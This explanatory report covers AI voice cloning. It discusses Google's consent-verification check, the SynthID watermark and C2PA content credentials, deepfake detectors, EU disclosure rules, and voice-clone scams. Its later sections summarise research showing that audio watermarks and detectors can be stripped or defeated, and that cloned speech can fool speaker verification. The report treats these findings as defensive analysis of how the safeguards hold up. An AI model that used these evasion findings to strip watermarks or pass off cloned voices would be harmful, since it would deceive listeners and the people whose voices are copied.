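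YouTube, which Google owns, endorsed the 2025 bill. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it that May, but there is no sign that either chamber has passed it. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Marking and disclosure in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for suppliers and users of AI systems. Suppliers must mark generated audio so that software can detect it. They must also design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes audio that resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic, so it covers a good copy of Ruth's voice.

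The marking duty falls mainly on Google, as the supplier of Gemini 4 Live. According to IT之家, all audio from the two December models carries SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark. A developer that sells a telephone agent under its own name may also be a supplier, and would then have to ensure the agent identifies itself as an AI. The repair company, as the user, would have to disclose that the voice is artificial. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

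These duties began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed giving suppliers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking rule, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on a shorter extension, to 2 December 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Live that day, but the extension would not have covered it because only systems on the market before August qualified.

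The Act can apply to an American company when people in the EU receive the system's output. It doesn't apply if the repair company calls only customers in the United States, but it could if the company's agent started calling customers in Ireland.

The company could meet most of its disclosure duties by opening the call with "This is the automated assistant from Miller Appliance Repair, speaking in a computer-generated voice." This includes the business's name, as the FCC requires, and lets a customer in Ireland know that both the caller and the voice are artificial. The company would also be much less likely to breach Google's impersonation rule, provided the agent doesn't later claim to be Ruth. It would still need the customer's consent before dialling.

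## What the consent check proves

Before a developer can copy Ruth's voice with Google's September text-to-speech models, Ruth has to record her spoken consent. The developer submits that recording, and Google's system compares it with the reference recording, as Constantin reported. A match is good evidence that the two recordings contain similar voices, but much weaker evidence that Ruth knew how her employer would use the copy or felt free to refuse.

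The evidence for a consent check in Gemini 4 Live is weaker, because it comes from the AI-written article by 赛博工位. The September models are therefore the better guide to how Google checks consent.

### The words the speaker has to read

Google Cloud published the exact consent sentence for Instant Custom Voice, its 2025 product. The speaker says "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to "Google using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". Google Cloud also supplies fixed translations, so a Spanish or Vietnamese speaker can read the sentence in their own language.

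Google may use the same sentence for Gemini. Constantin and Keverenge (2026, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*) both reported on the September check, but neither quotes the required wording or mentions whether Google checks the words as well as the voice. Constantin describes only a comparison of speakers.

If Google compared only the voices, a recording of Ruth reading a dishwasher manual would count as consent. Speech recognition makes it easy to check the words too. OpenAI rejects a consent recording if it departs from the script or if the speaker doesn't match the reference sample. Its script is almost identical to Google Cloud's, with OpenAI's name in place of Google's. Google has its own speech recognition, so it probably checks the words as well, but that is a guess.

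Google has not relied on the check everywhere. Keverenge reported that Google blocked voice replication in AI Studio in several places, including the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois. Texas and Illinois regulate voiceprints, and comparing two recordings may create one. Google may therefore have blocked the feature because running the check carries legal risk, rather than because it doubts that the check works. The blocks may not apply to Gemini 4 Live, or to developers who use the September models outside AI Studio.

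### How software compares two voices

Google's check is a form of speaker verification, software that scores how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. Google may use its own variant, but the standard method has three steps.

A neural network first turns each recording into a vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on recordings of thousands of people, so that it learns to give similar vectors to recordings of the same person, whatever the person is saying.

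The software then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. It then divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With vectors of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.

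Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, it accepts a pair that scores 0.96 and refuses one that scores 0.5. The score is not a probability, so 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that the speaker is the same.

No threshold gets every case right. Ruth's recordings will differ if she has a cold or changes her microphone, and some strangers sound like her. The software makes a false acceptance when it passes recordings of two different people, and a false refusal when it rejects two recordings of the same person. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more honest speakers.

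Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false refusals are equally common. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) measured it for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker verification network, on YouTube recordings of celebrities. The rate was 0.87% on the standard test and 2.12% on a harder test in which the two people in each mismatched pair had the same sex and nationality. So the error rate depends heavily on who the impostors are.

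Google's rates could be better than these because its system may be newer, or worse because a consent recording lasts only a few seconds, which gives the software less speech to analyze.

Honest speakers can also fail because their two recordings sound different. *Voice verification*, a help page from the AI video company Runway, suggests that people who keep failing use the same microphone for both recordings, with similar background noise, tone and pacing. Tone could be a small problem for Ruth, who recorded her reference sample in the warm voice she uses with customers and may read a legal sentence flatly.

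### A worked example

In this invented example, a company receives 10,000 requests to copy a voice, 100 of them dishonest. Its software wrongly accepts 1% of the dishonest requests and wrongly refuses 3% of the honest ones.

| Requests | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,603 | 297 | 9,900 |
| Dishonest | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 9,604 | 396 | 10,000 |

The check lets only one dishonest request through, but 297 of the 396 refusals, or 75%, are of honest people. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and the company would be wrong to close an account because of one.

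A stricter threshold might cut false acceptances to 0.1% and raise false refusals to 10%. The company would then stop nearly all of the 100 dishonest requests, but it would turn away 990 honest customers instead of 297. That is 770 more honest customers turned away for each extra dishonest request stopped, which gives the company a commercial reason to be lenient.

Letting people try again would help the honest ones. If each attempt were independent, only about 9 of the 9,900 would fail twice. In practice more would, because someone with a poor microphone will probably use it again.

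### Why dishonest requests are harder to catch

The weakest assumption in the example is that the software wrongly accepts 1% of dishonest requests. Researchers usually measure false acceptances by pairing recordings of different people more or less at random, but someone who wants to copy a voice without permission has a reason to look for a consent recording that will match.

Cloned speech is the obvious concern, because engineers build cloning systems to match a real person's voice. Wang and colleagues used speaker verification software to measure how closely VALL-E, the 2023 system described earlier, copied a voice. Its copies averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for real recordings of the same people and 0.34 for an earlier cloning system. Copies from some newer systems score about as high as real recordings.

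If half of the 100 dishonest requests passed, the company would create 50 unauthorised voices instead of one, even if its software had a false acceptance rate of 1% in ordinary tests. A low published error rate is therefore only reassuring if the tests included cloned speech and people trying to fool the check.

Repeated attempts can increase the chance of getting through. With a 1% chance of success each time, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a company still needs to limit them and investigate accounts that fail repeatedly.

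The check may also deter some dishonest requests. Someone who expects to need a consent recording may give up, or go to a company that doesn't ask for one. Error rates don't measure this effect, and the check could deter more requests than the software refuses.

### From matching voices to real consent

To treat a successful check as proof of consent, Google or a developer has to accept four claims:

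1. The two recordings match.
2. The same person made both recordings.
3. That person agreed to the copying.
4. That person agreed to this particular use of the copy.

The software checks only whether the recordings match. Each of the other claims needs an assumption that is usually true but fails in some important cases.

A match between the two recordings doesn't prove that the same person made both. Identical twins can sound so alike that both relatives and software mistake one for the other. Cloned speech is a more serious problem, because a synthetic consent recording could match a real sample of Ruth's voice even if she never agreed to anything. Google could use separate software to look for signs of synthetic speech, or check the upload for its own watermark. Neither Constantin nor Keverenge mentions such a step, and any detector would make some errors.

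The consent check can't prove that a person freely agreed to have their voice copied. For example, Ruth's manager might tell her that everyone on the phone team is recording the consent sentence this afternoon, and she might read it because she needs the job. Her recordings would match and she would say the right words, so software that checks only voices and words would find no problem. An outsider would need to know what happened before the recording, such as whether she could refuse without losing shifts.

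A child could also read the sentence correctly without being able to give valid consent. Speaker verification checks whether two recordings match and doesn't estimate the speaker's age. OpenAI bars children's voices when customers design a voice from a description. A company could use software to estimate a speaker's age, but it would misjudge some adults with high voices and some teenagers with low ones. The procedure doesn't work for parental consent either, because the parent's voice won't match the child's, and a recording of the child reading the sentence doesn't show that the parent agreed.

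The consent check doesn't prove that the speaker agreed to a particular use of their voice. Ruth may be happy for a copy of her voice to answer calls about broken dishwashers but not to chase customers for unpaid bills. Google Cloud's consent sentence doesn't distinguish between the two, so even if her consent is sincere, her employer could use the copy in ways she didn't agree to.

All four claims can be true and the copy can still harm someone other than the speaker. An impressionist might submit two recordings of their own imitation of a famous actor. The same person made both recordings and agreed to everything, so the check has worked as intended. But it protects the impressionist, and listeners will think they are hearing the actor.

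### Voices without a living speaker

The check can also block people with a legitimate claim to a voice. Google announced in September that developers could copy a voice they "have the rights to use", but a person can hold those rights and still be unable to provide a matching consent recording.

The clearest case is a dead speaker. A singer's daughter may have inherited the rights to her mother's voice, but a recording of the daughter won't match it. If the singer recorded her consent before she died, the software could accept that recording. It would still be unclear whether she would have wanted the copy to hold conversations with her fans, especially if nobody had raised the idea with her.

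People who have lost their speech to illness face a similar problem, and they have perhaps the best reason to want a copy of their voice. They may have hours of old recordings and be able to agree in writing, but they can't read a sentence aloud. A company could have its staff review documents instead, but that would be slower and more expensive than an automatic check, and not every company offers it. Runway, for example, allows no exceptions to its rule on whose voice a customer may submit.

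A licensed synthetic voice raises a different problem, because it may not belong to any one person. In October 2026, a developer asked on Google's forum whether such a voice could be the reference recording for Flash TTS. *Clarification on Voice Cloning and Licensing for Chirp3 / TTS Voices*, a post on another Google forum, asks whether customers may use Google's ready-made voices to create a custom voice, with Google or elsewhere.

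In both cases, permission depends on a licence. A synthetic voice could read the consent sentence and match itself very well, but its statement "I am the owner of this voice" wouldn't establish who owns it. If the voice came from an actor's recordings, whether anyone may copy it again would depend on the actor's contract. Checking the licence would be more useful here than comparing voices.

### What Ruth would need to know, and how she could withdraw

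Consent is worth more when it is informed (the person understands what the voice copy can do), scoped (it covers only certain uses) and revocable (the person can later withdraw it).

Live conversation makes it harder to inform the speaker properly, because Ruth can't read a script in advance. Her employer could instead let her listen to some test calls, including awkward ones in which the agent refuses a refund or deals with an angry customer. The speaker doesn't confirm having heard anything like this in either Google Cloud's consent sentence or OpenAI's.

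These sentences are very broad. Google Cloud's version names Google but not the developer, and gives no purpose or end date. Read literally, it records Ruth's permission for Google to create the model, but not for Miller Appliance Repair to use it.

Microsoft's statement partly fixes this, because it names the speaker and the company. Microsoft also uses the recording to check that the speaker is the person in the voice samples. For its professional voices, Microsoft requires the names the customer enters to match those in the recording. If the repair company sold Ruth's voice to an advertising agency, the recording would show that she had named a different company. The recording would help less if her employer found a new use for the copy.

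Vague consent wording could become a bigger problem as Google adds models. Suppose Ruth agreed in September to let her employer use her voice for recorded safety instructions. If Gemini 4 Live accepts the same voice ID, which is still unconfirmed, the company could use her voice in live calls without asking her again. The phrase "synthetic voice model" would cover both uses, even though holding a conversation in her voice is very different from reading instructions she has approved.

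OpenAI also lets engineers use one consent recording for several attempts at creating a voice, provided the same person is speaking. This is sensible if the first copy sounds bad and the engineer wants to try a better sample. But it means the engineer can make more copies without the speaker recording consent again.

Withdrawing consent is harder still, because the comparison happens when the developer creates the voice. If Ruth changes her mind in March, her January recording still matches. She would have to complain to Google or ask her employer to delete the copy.

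Google gives people more direct control in Voice Match, a feature that recognises a user's voice but doesn't copy it. When a user turns it off for their account, Google deletes the voice recordings from the account and the voice models from the user's devices, though deleting a model can take up to 24 hours and requires the device to be online. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Voice Match users control their own accounts and Ruth doesn't control her employer's. Google could still give each speaker a private link for withdrawing consent that would work regardless of who owned the project.

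OpenAI's guide lists "revoked" voices among the reasons a request may fail, so its system can apparently disable a voice. The guide doesn't say whether the speaker can directly ask for this. Even immediate deletion would stop only new speech, because anyone who had saved recordings of earlier calls would still have them.

### How other companies ask for consent

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, reviewed six voice-cloning companies in March 2025. At four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify), it found no technical safeguard to ensure the speaker had agreed. Customers only had to declare that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps that made unauthorised copying harder. Four of the six companies let people open an account with little more than a name or email address.

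Six companies are too few to show how common such weak checks were across the industry, and the findings are almost two years old. At least one of the four companies has since changed its procedure.

Until September 2026, developers using Speechify could declare consent by typing the speaker's full name and email address, so anyone who knew Ruth's could have filled in the form. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* says the company stopped accepting these declarations on 23 September. Speechify gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because, it said, "cloning a voice without checking the speaker agreed is a safety liability".

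In the new procedure, the developer enters the speaker's name and requests a phrase. Speechify issues a single-use phrase that expires after a short time and works only in that developer's workspace. The speaker reads it aloud, and the developer sends the recording with the voice sample. Speechify transcribes the recording to check the words, compares the voice with the sample and keeps the recording as evidence. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the company doesn't accept permission passed on by someone else.

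A new phrase for each request shows that the recording was made for that request, whereas a speaker could have recorded a fixed sentence two years ago for another project. The new phrase doesn't prove that a human produced the recording, and it doesn't remove pressure from an employer. Speechify also left existing voices unchanged, so copies that customers made with only a typed name and email address can still be in use.

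*Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proposes a simpler arrangement. It points out that the consent recording can also be the reference recording, because some systems can now copy a voice from a single sentence. A program would write a new sentence of about 20 words that states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model. The speaker would read it into a live microphone instead of uploading a file, and speech recognition would check the words.

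This would remove the need to compare two recordings and the false refusals it causes. Nobody could pair a real consent recording with a sample of someone else's voice, because there would be no separate sample. The quality of the copy could suffer, because twenty words last about eight seconds, which may be too short to capture a person's accent and rhythm. The live microphone makes old recordings harder to reuse, but software can't confirm that the sound reaching a microphone comes from a person in the room.

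| Design | What the speaker reads | Checks the words | Compares the voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September models | Consent statement, wording unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Fixed sentence that names OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Statement that names the speaker and the company | Yes, including the names | Yes |
| Speechify | New phrase for each request | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face (proposal) | New sentence that names the model | Yes | Unnecessary with a single recording |

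Before any of this, OpenAI requires customers to contact its sales team for permission to copy voices from recordings. A salesperson can ask who the customer is and what the voice is for, which comparing recordings can't establish. Google also vetted customers for Instant Custom Voice, but for Gemini 4 Live it reportedly asks for Tier 3 status instead.

Google could easily combine the best parts of these designs. For Ruth, it could issue a new phrase such as "I, Ruth, agree that Miller Appliance Repair may answer customer calls in a copy of my voice until December 2027." Speech recognition could check each part of it, and Google could disable the voice on the date she gave. Some people would stumble over the longer sentence and have to reread it. Her employer could still pressure her to read it, but could no longer claim that she had agreed to sales calls.

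## Watermarks, content credentials and other ways to recognise a cloned voice

Google checks consent when a developer creates a copied voice, but a customer who later hears Ruth's voice on the phone can't see the result of that check. The customer, or someone investigating the call afterwards, may still learn something from the marks Google adds to the audio.

Google labels cloned voices with both a watermark and content credentials. The watermark, SynthID, is an inaudible signal in the sound itself. Content credentials are a signed record attached to a file, in a format set by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In September 2026, Google said that every clip from its Gemini Audio models carries the watermark and that replicated voices also carry the credentials, according to Constantin.

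### Which marks Gemini 4 Live adds

Gemini 4 Live's audio almost certainly carries Google's SynthID watermark. The day after the launch, Google DeepMind said on the product page for its audio models that SynthID marks all of their output. The page doesn't name Gemini 4 Live, but IT之家 reported the same of both December models. Google had already promised this in June for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which also streams speech as it generates it. Gemini 4 Live is only a few days old, so for now the claim rests on Google's own statements.

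The evidence that Gemini 4 Live uses content credentials is much weaker. Google's September statement accompanied the release of two text-to-speech models, and neither McNeal nor Google DeepMind mentions credentials for Gemini 4 Live. Credentials would probably not reach the listener anyway, because live audio has nowhere to put them.

### How a watermark works

Google described how its SynthID watermark works in audio in November 2023, when it added the watermark to music from its Lyria model. Software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then adds a faint pattern, meant to be inaudible, and converts the result back into sound. A detector later looks for the pattern. Google hasn't published the details of the version it uses for speech.

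A much simpler watermark shows why detection is a matter of degree. Suppose the software adds a secret sequence w, made of +1s and −1s, to the speech x at a low strength α:

yᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ

The detector knows the sequence. It multiplies each sample of the audio by the matching number in w and takes the average:

score = (y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + y_N w_N) / N

The watermark adds α to the score every time, because each wᵢ multiplied by itself is 1. The speech has no connection with the sequence, so its contributions are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and they mostly cancel out. The more samples there are, the better they cancel. If σ is the typical size of a speech sample, the watermark stands out from the leftover speech by a factor of about

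z = α√N / σ

If the watermark is 1% as strong as the speech, fifteen seconds of audio at 24,000 samples per second (360,000 samples) gives an average z of 0.01 × √360,000 = 6. A detector that reports a watermark whenever z is above 4 will wrongly flag only about one unmarked clip in 30,000. But a four-second sentence gives an average z of only 3.1, so this detector would usually miss the watermark even in a perfect copy.

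The watermark is even harder to detect in telephone audio, which has 8,000 samples per second. If the line also halves the watermark's strength, the fifteen-second clip has a z of only 1.7, and the detector would need about 80 seconds of speech to reach an average z of 4.

This simple detector also fails if someone speeds the audio up slightly, because the samples no longer line up with the sequence. SynthID should do far better, since its designers can train a detector to handle damaged audio. But a long, clean recording gives any watermark detector more evidence than a short, damaged one.

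### How content credentials work

Content credentials rely on cryptography instead of a hidden sound. The company that makes the file writes a short record, called a manifest, with statements such as "an AI model generated this audio". It also computes a hash of the audio, a long number that changes completely if even one sample changes. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.

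Anyone with the file can then check it using software that recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The software also uses the company's public key to confirm the signature, and looks up whether the key belongs to a recognised signer. If every step succeeds, the person checking knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the audio since.

A content credential is stronger evidence than a watermark score, but it is easy to lose. Converting the file to another format changes the audio samples, so the credential no longer matches them, and many programs and websites discard attached records when they process a file. A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence of whether the voice was cloned.

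The September text-to-speech models can return a complete reply as a WAV file, a format that can hold a C2PA manifest. Google's developer guide doesn't mention credentials. It describes the files as having a 44-byte header, the minimum for a WAV file, so a manifest would have to come after the audio. Google may attach credentials only in some cases, such as when someone downloads a clip from AI Studio.

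Developers can also lose the credentials by following Google's instructions. To build a conversation between several custom voices, they have to generate each speaker's lines separately, then remove the headers or request raw audio, and join the pieces. The finished dialogue won't match the hash of any one piece. Developers could sign the new file, but it would carry their signature instead of Google's.

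### Why credentials don't fit a live call

By default, Google streams speech from the September models as raw audio, a sequence of measurements with no header and no place for a manifest. This format lets the developer's software play each piece as it arrives. Google's documentation for earlier live models specifies the same kind of output.

Google could send the manifest separately over the same connection. But an ordinary hash covers finished audio, and a live reply starts playing before the model has finished generating it. The C2PA standard now includes a method for live video that covers the stream in short segments, but it relies on a video container format, and telephone calls have no equivalent.

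Even if the repair company's software received a manifest, the software couldn't pass it to the customer. US telephone networks do carry one kind of signed record, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, but it is used to verify the caller's right to use a phone number, not the voice.

The C2PA standard offers a partial solution. A company can keep a copy of the manifest in a database and put a watermark in the audio that points to it. Anyone who detects the watermark can then look up the manifest, even after the original file is gone. Neither Constantin nor Google DeepMind mentions such a link for speech, and it would work only if the watermark survived the phone call.

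### One sentence, from Google's server to a second phone

Suppose the repair company's agent tells a customer, in Ruth's voice, "Your engineer can come on Thursday between two and four." The sentence lasts about four seconds. The customer has her phone on loudspeaker, and her son records the call on his own phone.

If Gemini 4 Live uses the same format as earlier live models, the sentence leaves Google's server as 24,000 samples per second of 16 bits each, or 384,000 bits per second. The company's telephone software reduces this to 8,000 samples of 8 bits, or 64,000 bits per second, the usual rate for a landline. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sample rate, so the limit falls from 12,000 Hz to 4,000 Hz, and any part of the watermark above 4,000 Hz is lost. A mobile network may then compress the sentence further.

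The customer's loudspeaker is weak at low frequencies, and her kitchen adds echo and the hum of a fridge. Her son's phone records all this, may apply noise reduction, and saves a compressed file.

| Stage | SynthID watermark | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Google's server | Present, according to Google | Unconfirmed, with no room in the raw audio |
| Telephone line | Weaker, by an unknown amount | None |
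| Loudspeaker and kitchen | Weaker still | None |
| Recording on the second phone | May be too weak to detect | None from Google |

The son's phone could add its own content credentials, if his recording app supports them. They would correctly show that the phone's microphone recorded the sound that afternoon, but someone might easily take this as proof that Ruth really spoke.

Better evidence exists on the caller's side. If the repair company saves the agent's speech before it enters the telephone network, that copy has the strongest watermark. The company's session logs and the telephone records can show which system made the call. Google may also have a record if the call was less than 55 days ago. A court or the police could ask for all of this, but the customer has only her son's recording.

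### How well audio watermarks survive

When Google introduced SynthID for music in 2023, it said the watermark was designed to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. According to PPC Land's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate lands with 70 language real time speech*, Google also says the watermark in translated speech remains detectable after processing. Google gave no detection rates in either case, and its 2023 list doesn't include telephone lines or re-recording.

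Independent researchers have mostly tested other watermarks, because Google hasn't released the code for SynthID's audio version. Their results are a guide to what is difficult, but SynthID could do better or worse.

AudioSeal, from Meta, is one of the watermarks researchers test most often. San Roman and colleagues introduced it in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024). Their own tests show that a watermark's reliability can vary greatly between common changes to the audio. The detector was essentially always right after MP3 compression, but its accuracy fell to 61% after a filter removed the low frequencies, when guessing would give 50%.

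In *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarking systems against 22 types of distortion in 109 settings. The distortions included ordinary signal processing, physical effects such as playing the audio aloud, and processing by AI models. None of the systems withstood all the distortions.

Özer and colleagues at Sony found a similar pattern in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (2025). They tested four systems on speech, music and environmental sounds, with compression, background noise and reverberation. Neural codecs, the programs that turn audio into tokens, did the most damage, even to watermarks trained to survive such codecs. A neural codec keeps what makes the audio sound right and discards the rest, which may include an inaudible watermark. Ordinary telephone networks use older kinds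 of compression, so this result is less worrying for phone calls than for audio that someone passes through another AI model.

A person could record the repair company's agent and use the recording to clone the voice with another company's system. In *VoiceMark* (2025), Haiyun Li and colleagues tested whether a watermark in a recording carries over into speech cloned from it. With existing watermarks, the detector's accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance. With a watermark they designed to carry over, it was above 95%. Unless SynthID has a similar design, a clone of Ruth's voice made this way probably wouldn't carry Google's watermark.

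Deliberate removal is harder to resist than accidental damage. *Yours or Mine?* (Yao et al., 2025) reports attacks on several neural audio watermarks that succeeded nearly 100% of the time, even when the attacker knew little about the system. *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking* (January 2026) found that another attack made leading watermarks much less reliable, while the speaker still sounded like the same person. Neither result is about SynthID, but it would be unwise to assume that Google's watermark can withstand a determined attacker.

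The watermark is therefore most useful against people who don't try to hide what they are doing. It can help a broadcaster check a clip a viewer sent in, or help a company find out which of its recordings are synthetic.

### Who can check for SynthID

In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a website that checks images, audio, video and text for the SynthID watermark, and invited journalists, researchers and media professionals to join a waiting list. For audio, the site shows which parts of a recording contain the watermark. Since February 2026, ordinary users have been able to upload an audio file to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it.

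Both tools need a recording. A customer who became suspicious during a call could put it on loudspeaker, record it on a second device and upload the file while keeping the caller talking. Few people would do this, and the recording would be especially hard to check. Google hasn't announced a tool that checks a call in progress.

It seems feasible for Google to add a SynthID detector to its phones, although the line would compress the audio before it reached them. Some Pixel phones already have Scam Detection, which analyses calls on the device for conversation patterns typical of scams. But putting a SynthID detector on millions of phones would make it easier to study for anyone who wanted to defeat it. It would also flag every honest business that uses Gemini, so customers might soon learn to ignore the warning.

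A positive result wouldn't show the customer who made the call. Some watermarks can hold a short code. AudioSeal's code has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different codes, enough to distinguish many customers or models. Google's public tools report whether SynthID is present, but not which developer's account produced the audio. Google might be able to identify the account from its own records.

### Google's model, some other AI, or the real person

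The customer might want to know whether Google's model made the voice on the phone, whether any AI made it, and whether it is really Ruth. SynthID only provides evidence about Google's AI. The table shows how the answers can differ.

| What the customer hears | SynthID watermark | Synthetic speech | Ruth speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth on the phone | No | No | Yes |
| Ruth's own recording, edited with Google's AI | Probably | Partly or not at all | Yes |
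| Gemini 4 Live in a copy of Ruth's voice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 4 Live in a preset voice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another company's copy of Ruth's voice | Normally no | Yes | No |
| A human impressionist | No | No | No |

The second row matters because Google DeepMind says SynthID can show whether speech "has been created or edited using Google AI". If Ruth admitted on tape that the company overcharges its customers, and someone used Google's AI to clean up the recording, the file could carry the watermark. Her employer might then cite the watermark to dismiss a real admission as fake.

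A missing watermark is even less informative. The voice could be Ruth's or an impressionist's, or it could come from another company's model, or from Google's own model if a bad phone line removed the watermark. This is SynthID's main weakness for a customer who fears fraud, because a criminal can choose a cloning system that doesn't use it.

Speaker verification doesn't solve the problem either, because a good copy may score as high as Ruth's real voice. The customer would learn more by hanging up and ringing the number she already has for Ruth.

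### Detectors that don't need a watermark

Other software looks for signs of synthetic speech in the sound itself, whoever made the recording. Engineers train a neural network on large collections of real and synthetic recordings, and it learns small differences between them, such as unnatural detail at high frequencies or transitions between sounds that a human mouth wouldn't produce. It then scores each new recording for such signs.

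These detectors can do very well on the kinds of speech they were trained on, but companies keep releasing new speech models, whose flaws may be different or much smaller.

In one part of ASVspoof 2021, a contest for detectors of synthetic speech, the organisers sent real and synthetic speech over telephone and internet lines. The best detector had an equal error rate of 1.32%. In another part, which used compressed audio from a wider range of sources and speech generators, the best rate was 15.64%. Detectors prepared for phone lines could still work well over them, but unfamiliar material caused far more errors. The speech generators in that contest are now very old, so neither figure is a good guide to how well a detector would recognise Gemini 4 Live.

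Detectors have done worse in more recent tests on recordings from the internet. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested them on 56.5 hours of audio that had circulated online in 2024. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real recording. The AUC of open-source audio detectors was on average 48% lower than on older test collections, a drop that would take a nearly perfect detector to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on part of the new material did better, but human forensic analysts were still more accurate than the commercial ones.

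Synthetic speech is also harder to detect after it has been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Müller and colleagues tested this in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, and the equal error rate of the best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Playback masks some of the flaws the detector relies on and adds the room's echo and noise. When the researchers retrained the detector with simulated room echoes, the rate fell to 11.0%, still more than twice the original.

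This is close to what happened in the customer's kitchen, except that her son's recording had also been through a telephone line. At an error rate of 18.2%, a detector would wrongly flag about 182 of every 1,000 genuine recordings. A bank could ask a caller more questions because of such a score, but it shouldn't use the score to accuse anyone of fraud.

Unlike a SynthID check, these detectors can work during a call, and several companies sell them to banks and call centres. They need a few seconds of speech to give a useful score. Because they usually run on the business's side of the line, they can help a bank check whether a caller's voice is cloned, but they do little for someone who answers a cloned call at home.

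### YouTube's search for copied voices

In October 2025, YouTube began offering creators a likeness detection tool that helps them find AI-generated copies of themselves. To enrol, a creator proves their identity with an official document and a short video of their face. YouTube then searches uploaded videos and shows the creator those that seem to contain their face. The creator can ask for the removal of any that are AI-generated.

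YouTube's likeness detection tool at first looked only for faces. YouTube added voice in September 2026, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026), which describes it as an additional layer to make matches more accurate. This suggests that the tool uses voice to support a face match, in which case it might still miss a cloned voice in a video that shows no face.

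A match shows that a video resembles the creator, but not that AI made it. When YouTube launched the tool, it warned that the results could include genuine clips of the creator. This is less of a problem for a creator than for a bank, because the creator usually knows whether they said something and can pick out the fake clips.

The same approach would suit Ruth if someone posted an advert in her voice and she could enrol. It wouldn't help with the phone calls. YouTube can search the videos people upload to its servers, but a call from the repair company's agent reaches one customer and usually leaves no public recording to search.

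## Voice-cloning fraud and impersonation: how it works and how common it is

Someone who gets a suspicious call usually has no detection software and only a few minutes to decide what to do. It is hard to tell how often criminals use cloned voices in these calls, partly because the available statistics mix several kinds of wrongdoing.

### Impersonation, fraud and unauthorised use

Impersonation means pretending to be someone else. Fraud means deceiving people to get money, information or something else of value. Unauthorised use of a voice means copying or using it without its owner's permission. A criminal who phones a mother in her daughter's cloned voice and demands a ransom does all three, but each can happen without the others.

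Miller Appliance Repair, from the earlier example, could commit impersonation, fraud or unauthorised use of a voice without committing the other two. If its agent tells a customer "Yes, this is Ruth", that is impersonation, but Ruth has agreed to lend her voice and the customer loses nothing. If the company sells repair plans it never means to honour, through an agent that has a preset voice and says it is automated, it commits fraud without impersonating anyone. If it keeps using Ruth's voice after her permission ends, but in honest and clearly labelled calls, that is only unauthorised use.

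Fraud statistics miss some harmful calls. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that a magician received $150 for making the audio and that the political consultant behind the call had to pay a $6 million fine. The call used the president's voice without permission but didn't ask voters for money, so it wouldn't appear in a total of fraud losses.

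### What a cloned voice adds to a scam

Scam calls often rely on an alarming story, a fake caller ID and pressure to act quickly. These tactics worked before voice cloning, and what a copied voice adds depends on the type of scam.

In a family emergency scam, the caller claims to be a relative who needs money after an arrest, an accident or a kidnapping. Without a cloned voice, the caller has to hope the victim mistakes a stranger for the relative, or pose as a lawyer or police officer speaking on the relative's behalf. A cloned voice seems to prove who is calling before the victim thinks to ask. Flaws in the clone are also easier to excuse, because people expect a frightened relative to sound different from usual.

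A criminal posing as an executive tells an employee to make an urgent payment. The FBI counts this as business email compromise because the order often comes by email. A cloned voice is most useful when the employee doubts the email, because the criminal can call in the boss's voice to confirm the order, which may reassure the employee. It adds less in a large company where the employee has never spoken to the chief executive.

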